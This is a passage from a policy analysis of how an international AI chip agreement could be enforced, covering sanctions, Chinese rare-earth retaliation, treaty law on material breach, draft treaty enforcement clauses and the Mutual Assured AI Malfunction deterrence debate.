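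Long-running technology controls have done better at limiting capability. For four decades the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that denying critical components held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons, although communist mismanagement did far more damage to the two economies. Similar restrictions did not stop India or Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, but Hufbauer and colleagues judge that they delayed the work by years.

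Sanctions on a state that tampered with chips could follow the same pattern. The state might refuse to readmit inspectors but struggle to obtain memory and spare parts. Limiting its supplies would be useful, but the allies would have to maintain narrow controls on scarce goods for years, since a ban on something like Chinese furniture would do almost nothing to slow a training run.

It is much harder to tell whether sanctions deter other countries, because no dataset can record an invasion that a government privately decided against. China may have become more cautious about attacking Taiwan after seeing the losses Russia has suffered since 2022, or it may have learned to prepare better.

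### A threat made before the violation

A chip agreement could specify in advance which sanctions would follow tampering. Most recorded sanctions episodes began after the target had already done something the sender objected to. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (2020) lists three reasons why a threat may work: the target fears the cost, learns how determined the sender is, or sees that the sender would be embarrassed at home if it backed down. A written penalty for one act that inspectors can verify should help with all three. The target would also only have to keep its promise not to tamper, which is easier than conceding territory or power.

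The data cannot show how often such standing threats succeed, because they include these threats mainly when they have failed. Morgan and colleagues generally leave out a country that obeys a law threatening sanctions, and open a case only once it breaks the law. They explain that they would otherwise have to count a threat against every country in the world, which would greatly overstate how well threats work.

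One of those failures closely resembles the chip case. The Glenn Amendment of 1994 required the American president to cut off aid and restrict exports to any country that tested a nuclear device without being a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The law was public, and an underground nuclear explosion is easy to detect. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. The United States imposed the sanctions, but they threatened American grain sales to Pakistan, and within months Congress had let the president waive many of them. Other governments may have decided against testing partly because of the law, but India and Pakistan thought their security was at stake and were willing to accept the sanctions.

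Before 2022, Western governments were clear with Russia about which act they would punish but vague about the penalty. They did not announce that they would freeze the central bank's reserves, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted it. A penalty cannot deter a target that does not expect it. Clinton's threat to China had a different weakness. Beijing understood the penalty but doubted that Washington would accept the consequences of imposing it.

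The parties to a chip agreement should therefore name particular sanctions in the text, choose ones they could sustain, and pass the necessary laws before anyone tampers. They could not count on sanctions to change a violator's mind in time, because even the successful episodes in Hufbauer's data lasted 4.4 years on average, and a government can train a model in a few months.

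## Retaliation by the punished state

A country hit with sanctions can retaliate. Since 2023, China has responded to American chip controls and tariffs by restricting exports of minerals that foreign factories need. In 2025, this pressure helped persuade the United States to suspend some of its own restrictions.

### When a penalty is worth imposing

A government deciding whether to punish a violator has to weigh the target's counter-leverage as well as its own costs. Let B be the expected benefit of the penalty, such as slowing the violator's AI work and discouraging others. Let C be the punisher's own cost, mainly lost sales. If the target retaliates with probability s and causes harm H, the penalty is worth imposing only when

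**B > C + sH.**

The numbers below are invented. They compare a weak country and a strong one that both tampered with governed chips.

| | Weak violator | Strong violator |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the penalty (B) | 10 | 20 |
| Punisher's own cost (C) | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of retaliation (s) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Harm if the target retaliates (H) | 2 | 25 |
| Expected harm from retaliation (sH) | 1 | 20 |
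| Net result for the punisher | +7 | −6 |

The strong country's violation is more dangerous, so punishing it is worth twice as much, but the punisher still does better not to punish it. Retaliation can deter the punisher even when it isn't certain. If retaliation would cause a harm of 25, the punisher should hold back whenever it puts the chance of retaliation above 56 per cent.

Stockpiles that cut the harm from 25 to below 17.5 would make the penalty worthwhile again. The punisher could also choose a milder penalty. One with a benefit of 8, a cost of 1 and an expected harm from retaliation of 4 would leave the punisher with a net gain of 3. The strong country would then suffer less than the weak one for a worse offence, and its further loss (L in the deterrence formula) might be too small to deter it.

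Retaliation also harms the state that retaliates, so its threat is more believable when that harm is small. Sinica Podcast, a series on current affairs in China, describes restricting rare earths as a uniquely low-cost way for Beijing to retaliate, while restricting batteries would put far more at stake. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors. They earn China little, but a carmaker without magnets has to stop production and will complain to its government, while no industry lobbies for deterring future violators.

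### Mineral controls before the truce

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its restrictions on chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China extended the licence requirement to graphite that October, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for another round of chip controls (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026). The Biden administration did not relax its controls in response to any of these measures.

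In February, Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that China would restrict more minerals, probably including rare earths, and that each round would do more damage. In April, two days after President Trump announced much higher tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets that contain them, to any country. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

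Also in May, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules. China then cut rare-earth exports severely enough to alarm manufacturers. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says China stopped these exports entirely, but Chinese customs data put magnet exports in May about three-quarters below their level a year earlier. The United States restricted exports of chip design software, ethane and aircraft parts to China. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would approve more rare-earth exports and the United States would lift those new restrictions. The United States lifted them within weeks, and H20 sales resumed in July.

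By then mineral controls had clearly changed American technology policy. But Washington had imposed the software restrictions only weeks earlier, largely to pressure Beijing, so lifting them returned the policy to where it had been in the spring.

### The subsidiaries rule and the 2025 truce

On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began automatically applying the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, according to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Until then, a subsidiary of a listed firm could usually keep buying American goods unless BIS had listed it separately.

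China responded ten days later with its widest controls yet. It added five more rare earths and restricted the technology for processing them. It also planned to require licences for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Uses in advanced chips would be reviewed individually. The newsletter Programmable Mutter pointed out that China was deliberately copying the United States, which had long claimed authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

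Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The table draws on the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), which lists each side's commitments but does not pair them. The pairings in the first three rows broadly follow statements China's commerce ministry made at the time.

| China suspended or withdrew | The United States suspended or withdrew |
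|---|---|
| The October 2025 controls on rare earths and related goods | The subsidiaries rule, and the threatened 100 per cent tariff |
| Retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025, and trade bans on listed American companies | 10 percentage points of its tariffs over fentanyl; higher "reciprocal" tariffs also stayed suspended |
| Port fees and sanctions on shipping companies | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping |
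| The ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | No specific counterpart |
| Investigations of American chip companies, and the block on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants | No specific counterpart |

China also promised to buy American soybeans and to curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

The subsidiaries rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the suspension was first announced by the Treasury secretary in a television interview, not by BIS. This suggests that the White House was treating the rule as part of a trade negotiation.

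Each government kept its main controls. The United States still barred sales of its best chips and chipmaking machines to China. China suspended the October measures but kept the April licensing system. It also promised general licences that would make exports easier. The White House called this a "de facto removal" of the controls, but Beijing could presumably stop issuing those licences more easily than it could pass a new law.

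### When the suspension fell due

The Bureau of Industry and Security had written the suspension so that the subsidiaries rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return until 10 January 2027. Automatic penalties in a chip agreement would have the same weakness if one official could delay them with a short notice.

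China extended its side of the truce on 9 November, the day the American notice appeared. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the October rare-earth controls would also stay suspended until 10 January. The ministry likewise extended the suspension of its measures against 16 American entities on one list and 11 on another, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

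A week later, just before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. The rule threatened a large part of China's computing supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would be renting nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027. The day after the rule was issued, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia on the Entity List.

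China extended its suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November, as scheduled.

This is the best recent evidence that the United States can tighten chip controls without immediate retaliation. But The Straits Times attributes Beijing's patience to circumstances that may not last. Xi wanted calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, had another meeting with Trump planned for December, and was waiting to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch". The Commerce Department therefore has a reason to enforce the rule gently, which could weaken the penalty even if the rule stays in force.

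### Pressure on individual companies

China can also retaliate against the firms whose products its rivals restrict. In May 2023 its internet regulator said products from Micron, the American memory maker, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator gave few details. Chinese customers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic suppliers, so the ban did China little harm. Micron lost much of its business with Chinese data centres, but the United States still tightened its chip controls five months later.

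The case against Nvidia was more useful in negotiations. In December 2024, a week after a new round of American controls, China's market regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. In September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antitrust law. The law allows fines of 1 to 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year. The White House then listed the end of such investigations among China's concessions in the truce. The timing made the case look like something China had prepared to trade away, though there may have been a real legal question about Mellanox.

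Nexperia's case was harder to settle because it involved a third country. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The day after the subsidiaries rule took effect, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared Europe would lose production and know-how. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded Wingtech. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70 per cent of its chips. Honda had to cut production, and European carmakers warned they might have to as well.

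China agreed in the truce to help restart the shipments, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. Nexperia's owners and managers continued their legal dispute. In the latest claim, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). A Dutch court has ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the order has no effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

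The Nexperia case is more worrying for a chip agreement because the company's chips are cheap and ordinary. ASML's monopoly would give the Netherlands great power over a violator, but China could respond by withholding parts from German car factories, and Germany would then put pressure on the Dutch government.

### How long the leverage will last

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. It also refines about 90 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and makes an even larger share of the magnets, but it mines a smaller share of the ore. Competitors struggle mainly with separating the metals, which takes specialised plants and experienced staff and earns little when Chinese prices are low.

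Other countries can build those plants, but it takes years. After China held back shipments to Japan during a 2010 dispute, Japan paid for new supplies from Australia. Over about a decade, it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 to 60 per cent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. MP Materials plans to open a much larger magnet factory in 2028. Some of the heavier rare earths, which help magnets work at high temperatures, will probably be harder to replace.

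Stockpiles can cover part of the wait. If a new refinery would take three years and manufacturers hold six months of supplies, a ban could hurt them for 30 months. A two-year stockpile would cut that to 12 months. Early in 2026 the Trump administration announced a minerals reserve worth about $12 billion, but the money will not help much if China does not license enough exports to fill the reserve.

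Smuggling also weakens China's leverage, as it does America's. After China banned antimony exports to the United States, American imports of the metal from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of it was probably Chinese. Beijing can use its licensing system to find such routes, because the system collects information about foreign customers and what they make. Sinica Podcast describes the system as a form of surveillance that lets Beijing adjust how much pressure it applies.

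Using the leverage gives other countries a reason to become less dependent on China. UnHerd (2025) argued that China's October controls might push Washington to develop its own minerals faster, just as American controls had pushed China to make more chips. That seems right, but the two countries may take about the same time to do so. Huawei could be making far more chips by 2030, when American factories might also have other sources of magnets. China could then restrict other goods, such as batteries or ingredients for medicines, though that would hurt it more. China would probably still have strong counter-leverage under an agreement signed in the next few years.

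### Would a chip penalty be traded away?

On a pessimistic reading of these events, the United States now treats export controls as concessions to trade in negotiations. It suspended the subsidiaries rule after China threatened the US supply of rare earths, lifted its software restrictions for the same reason, and linked H20 chip sales to the supply of magnets. It had also relaxed the ban on ZTE during trade talks in 2018, well before China had these mineral controls. On this reading, the United States would trade away a penalty for tampering at the next summit.

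The opposing reading is that both governments traded away their newest measures and kept the ones they cared about most. American controls on the best chips have survived every round of talks since 2022, and Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, notes that Washington has also tightened them in that time. China has kept its legal powers to restrict minerals and its policy of replacing American technology.

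The second reading fits the facts better, but it suggests that a penalty for tampering might not last. Sanctions for tampering would be new and meant to change Beijing's behaviour, so they would resemble the subsidiaries rule more than the long-standing ban on advanced chips. Officials could easily come to see lifting them in return for a promise as a success. A penalty that tightened an existing chip control might last longer. The overseas data-centre rule is an early test of whether it would. Its compliance deadline in February 2027 falls more than a month after the truce expires, so the two governments could weaken the rule before it cuts off any customers.

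Fear of retaliation can also keep a state from imposing the full penalty. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would double America's lead over China in available computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China can make. Rhodium instead expects a muddled middle course, partly because Washington worries about how Beijing would respond. In the formula's terms, the United States would gain a good deal from enforcing its rules but is unsure that the gain exceeds C + sH.

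### Retaliation against inspectors

Under a chip agreement, the punished state could also retaliate against the inspections. It could expel inspectors, reject those from particular countries, switch off cameras or forbid its companies to hand over data. These steps would hurt it much less than a trade war and would make its next violation harder to detect.

Governments have retaliated by expelling weapons inspectors or restricting their work. In November 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of the UN inspection teams, and the rest left in protest. The teams returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors because the Security Council had condemned a rocket launch. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, when the agency's Board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation. The following year Iran barred several of the agency's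 most experienced inspectors after Western governments criticised it again.

In the North Korean and Iranian cases, criticism alone set off the retaliation. A board that wanted to keep its inspectors in China would therefore have a reason to soften or delay a finding of tampering, even before anyone proposed a penalty.

Expelling inspectors can make violations much harder to deter. In the earlier deterrence table, when inspectors caught nine in ten violations and half of those caught were punished, the violator's further loss had to exceed about 17 units to deter a violation. If an expulsion reduced detection to three in ten, the necessary loss would rise to about 62.

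In August 2026, China barred its companies from working with American compliance and certification bodies, including on mandatory factory inspections, according to ChinaTechNews's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). The order was part of China's response to American trade restrictions and did not concern AI chips. But a similar order could make it illegal for a Chinese data centre to admit an American auditor, and the operator would then have to break either Chinese law or the terms of its export licence.

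Financial regulation offers a more hopeful example. For more than a decade, China stopped American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing for three years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by the end of the year the regulators said they had full access. The companies wanted American investors, the penalty had a deadline, and China had little to gain by comparison from keeping the auditors' files closed.

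A chip agreement could use the same approach by making operating licences depend on access. If inspectors had to visit a site before its chips could receive another licence, a country that expelled them would lose the use of those chips within weeks. This would not work on chips whose licence checks the violator had already defeated, and it would give China another reason to refuse governed chips. Without an arrangement like this, the United States could only expel China's inspectors in return. China would probably lose less from this than the United States would from the expulsion of its own inspectors, because Chinese analysts could learn a good deal about American data centres from company announcements and planning records.

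## Suspending or leaving the agreement, and the use of force

A government that is afraid to restrict trade with a violator could respond by no longer complying with the agreement either. The violator would then lose only the benefit of the other side's restraint. If this did not stop the violator, other states might consider sabotaging or attacking its AI projects.

### What the law allows

The standard rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. China has joined it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it treats many of the rules as binding custom.

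Article 60 allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. A state commits one by repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or by violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. One broken seal would probably not qualify, but secretly freeing thousands of chips from the agreed limits almost certainly would. The lawful responses depend on how many parties there are and how the breach affects them:

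- In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it.
- In a larger treaty, the other members may unanimously suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A member that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

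The drafters wrote the last rule with disarmament in mind. It would also suit a limit on AI training, because the United States could not resume training with respect to China alone while still observing its limit with respect to Japan.

A state that invokes Article 60 must give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. A large training run could finish in that time, so a chip agreement would need its own, faster procedure.

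An injured state can also take a countermeasure, an act that would normally break one of its obligations but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in 2001. In its commentary, the commission distinguishes countermeasures, which are meant to make the violator comply, from suspension under Article 60. Countermeasures may not involve force, and under the commission's *Article 51. Proportionality*, they must be commensurate with the injury.

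In a passage reprinted by the law students' association ILSA, the commission considers a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one. It gives the example of a 1978 dispute in which France stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by moving to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators accepted that response.

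A countermeasure meant only to punish would therefore be unlawful. But this rule restricts chip suppliers less than it seems to, because a state needs no special justification for refusing to sell something it never promised to sell.

### When leaving hurts the violator

Withdrawal is restorative in Iklé's sense, because the injured state is then free to build what it had given up. It can still hurt a violator that expects to lose the race that follows. It can also benefit the violator, as the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty benefited Russia.

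A simple model separates these cases. Suppose the agreement, if everyone keeps it, is worth zero to both sides. If the injured state leaves, both sides race to build more powerful AI, and the injured state wins with probability w. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. There is also a probability x that the race ends in a catastrophe costing each side 1,000. The expected results are:

**Injured state: (1 − x)(2w − 1) × 100 − 1,000x**

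**Violator: −(1 − x)(2w − 1) × 100 − 1,000x**

Suppose too that the injured state would lose 40 by staying in the agreement and tolerating the cheating. Its threat to leave is credible only if it would lose less by leaving. The threat can deter only if the violator's result is below zero.

| Situation | w | x | Injured state's result | Violator's result | The threat to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
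| Injured state ahead | 0.7 | 5% | −12 | −88 | Credible and painful |
| Evenly matched | 0.5 | 1% | −10 | −10 | Credible but mild |
| Violator ahead | 0.3 | 1% | −50 | +30 | Empty, and the violator would welcome it |
| Injured state ahead, more dangerous race | 0.7 | 10% | −64 | −136 | Painful but empty |

In the last row, both sides fear the race so much that the injured state would rather put up with cheating than start racing. This could easily happen under an agreement that governments signed because they were afraid of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. A president who had justified a treaty with that figure could hardly respond to a violation by threatening to run the same risk.

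However, tolerating the cheating may be dangerous too. If the violator's project alone had a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, staying in the agreement would cost the injured state about 88 instead of 40, and the threat in the last row would become credible again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, shows how this differs from nuclear deterrence. A state considering a nuclear first strike should hold back unless the prize is worth more than

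**(I + (1 − π)D) / π,**

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. In the AI race, the model assumes that nobody can retaliate against a leader with a superior AI system under its control. If the leader loses control of the system, the other side suffers as well, so holding back does not keep it safe.

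At present the threat to leave would work better for the United States than for China, because the United States has far more computing power. But the United States might lose its lead during a long violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If inspectors took that long to discover that China was cheating, the two countries could start the race about even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

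### Responses short of leaving

The parties could agree on smaller responses in advance and use them in order of severity.

| Response | What it might involve | Restorative or punitive |
|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Weekly visits and permanent cameras at the violator's sites | Mostly restorative, though the violator loses some secrecy |
| Matching increases in permitted computing | Other members may carry out a training run as large as the illegal one | Restorative |
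| Partial suspension | Other members stop sharing data but keep to the training limit | Restorative |
| Surrender of hardware | The violator gives up the tampered chips, or a larger number | Restorative up to the number tampered with, punitive beyond it |
| Loss of privileges | The violator loses its vote or its right to buy members' chips | Punitive |

Matching increases are the easiest to justify as proportionate, but they work against the purpose of an agreement to limit training. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations and one member secretly does a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If five other members each responded with a run of the same size, they would together do five times as much forbidden training as the violator.

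The members could instead subtract the excess from the violator's later allowance. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the next period, plus another 30 per cent as a penalty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol, so this kind of penalty works only if the violator also has a reason to stay.

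Partial suspension avoids extra training but can leave the injured state knowing less about its rival, as the reciprocal restrictions under New START did. More inspections are therefore the best first response if the violator will accept them. If it refuses, the other members at least learn that it may have more to hide.

### What the draft agreements provide

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written unusually detailed enforcement clauses. Their draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to operate in a monitored facility. Articles X to XII set out what should happen when one member suspects another:

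1. The suspected state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the agreement's Executive Council for help or request a challenge inspection. If the Council approves the inspection, the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
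4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. The acting state publishes its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews whether the action was justified.

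The deadlines are in hours and days, whereas the IAEA's Board took fifteen months after its June 2025 finding against Iran to report to the Security Council. But the agreement's Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve challenge inspections by consensus. Either government could presumably block an inspection of its own sites, and could also block a finding of a violation if that required consensus.

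Protective Actions avoid this obstacle because a member with credible evidence can act without waiting for the Council. In a dispute between the two leading powers, the draft therefore depends on one being willing to attack the other. Its precedents are the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet worm and the bombing of Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will work.

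The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many states deny that this right covers a threat that is still developing. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, so the agreement's members could not authorise one another to bomb a country that had never joined it.

Under Article XV, a state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build a superintelligence. These terms should discourage a violator from leaving, but they also stop an injured state from using withdrawal as a penalty, since that state would lose its own chips. Article XI doesn't give the injured state a right to resume training either. It might claim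 that right under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, but the violator would surely dispute the claim.

Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences. They suggest that worried governments could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. This would work better than a promise of sanctions, but the host countries would have to be willing to defy the United States or China.

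Other proposals are less specific. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation, in which an authority collects some money in advance to limit evasion and recovers the rest later. The measures they would use after a violation, such as fines and the seizure of chips, depend on a regulator being able to enter the data centre, and a government that had ordered the tampering could refuse entry.

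An operator can physically cut the power to a whole facility from one point, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. They do not examine what would happen if the host government ordered the operator to keep the power on.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical convention is the better model for punishment because it allows members to restrict a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN, whereas the nuclear treaty specifies no penalty.

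In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. The cartel would enforce standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, and companies would join partly to avoid losing access to valuable markets. Exclusion would seriously threaten a company that sells abroad, but much less so a government with a large home market.

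### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

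Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. States could also use MAIM to enforce a chip agreement, by threatening sabotage in response to tampering.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that under MAIM a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. This is the same "heads you lose, tails we're even" problem, which Iklé would have recognised. The comparison is not exact, because a state that builds a data centre and then loses it has wasted billions of dollars. But that loss is small compared with what the state would gain by dominating the world.

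Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and the threat might persuade it to avoid the riskiest methods. They may be right, but slowing a violator achieves less than deterring it.

#### Unclear red lines

A threat of sabotage works only if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, argues that this trigger comes too late and is too hard to monitor. AI could take over research gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack, or the recursion could be over before a rival noticed it. The plan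 is also circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but they are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a national blackout would be obvious, whereas a rival might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research.

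Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Tampering with governed chips would suit this approach, because an inspector can identify a broken seal much more easily than a dangerous advance in research.

#### Sabotage that fails or escalates

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In war games he took part in, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

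A state whose first attack failed would have to give up or attack more heavily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, warns that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Nuclear powers would find it hard to believe that threat from each other. Israel could bomb a Syrian reactor without risking nuclear retaliation, but an American president could not assume the same about bombing a Chinese data centre.

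Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce that danger. But a doctrine under which sabotage counts as self-defence could also make leaders quicker to use it, though governments might attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

Escalation could also start by mistake. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller points out that victims may not be able to tell who carried out a covert attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right, but a government that blamed the wrong country, or mistook an ordinary failure for sabotage, could still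 retaliate.

#### Hidden sites

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to follow a rival's AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are hard to hide, because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and most laboratories have poor security. They accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence.

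Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At typical training speed, 10,000 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A violator could therefore break a strict agreement at a site its rivals had never found, though it would have more trouble hiding an attempt to overtake the world's leading AI companies.

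#### Protection instead of threats

Some researchers at RAND would reduce the incentive to attack rather than threaten more attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking.

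This conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation. It would also make it harder to uphold a chip agreement by force. If China protected its data centres well enough to survive American sabotage, they would also survive sabotage carried out after inspectors found tampered chips inside.
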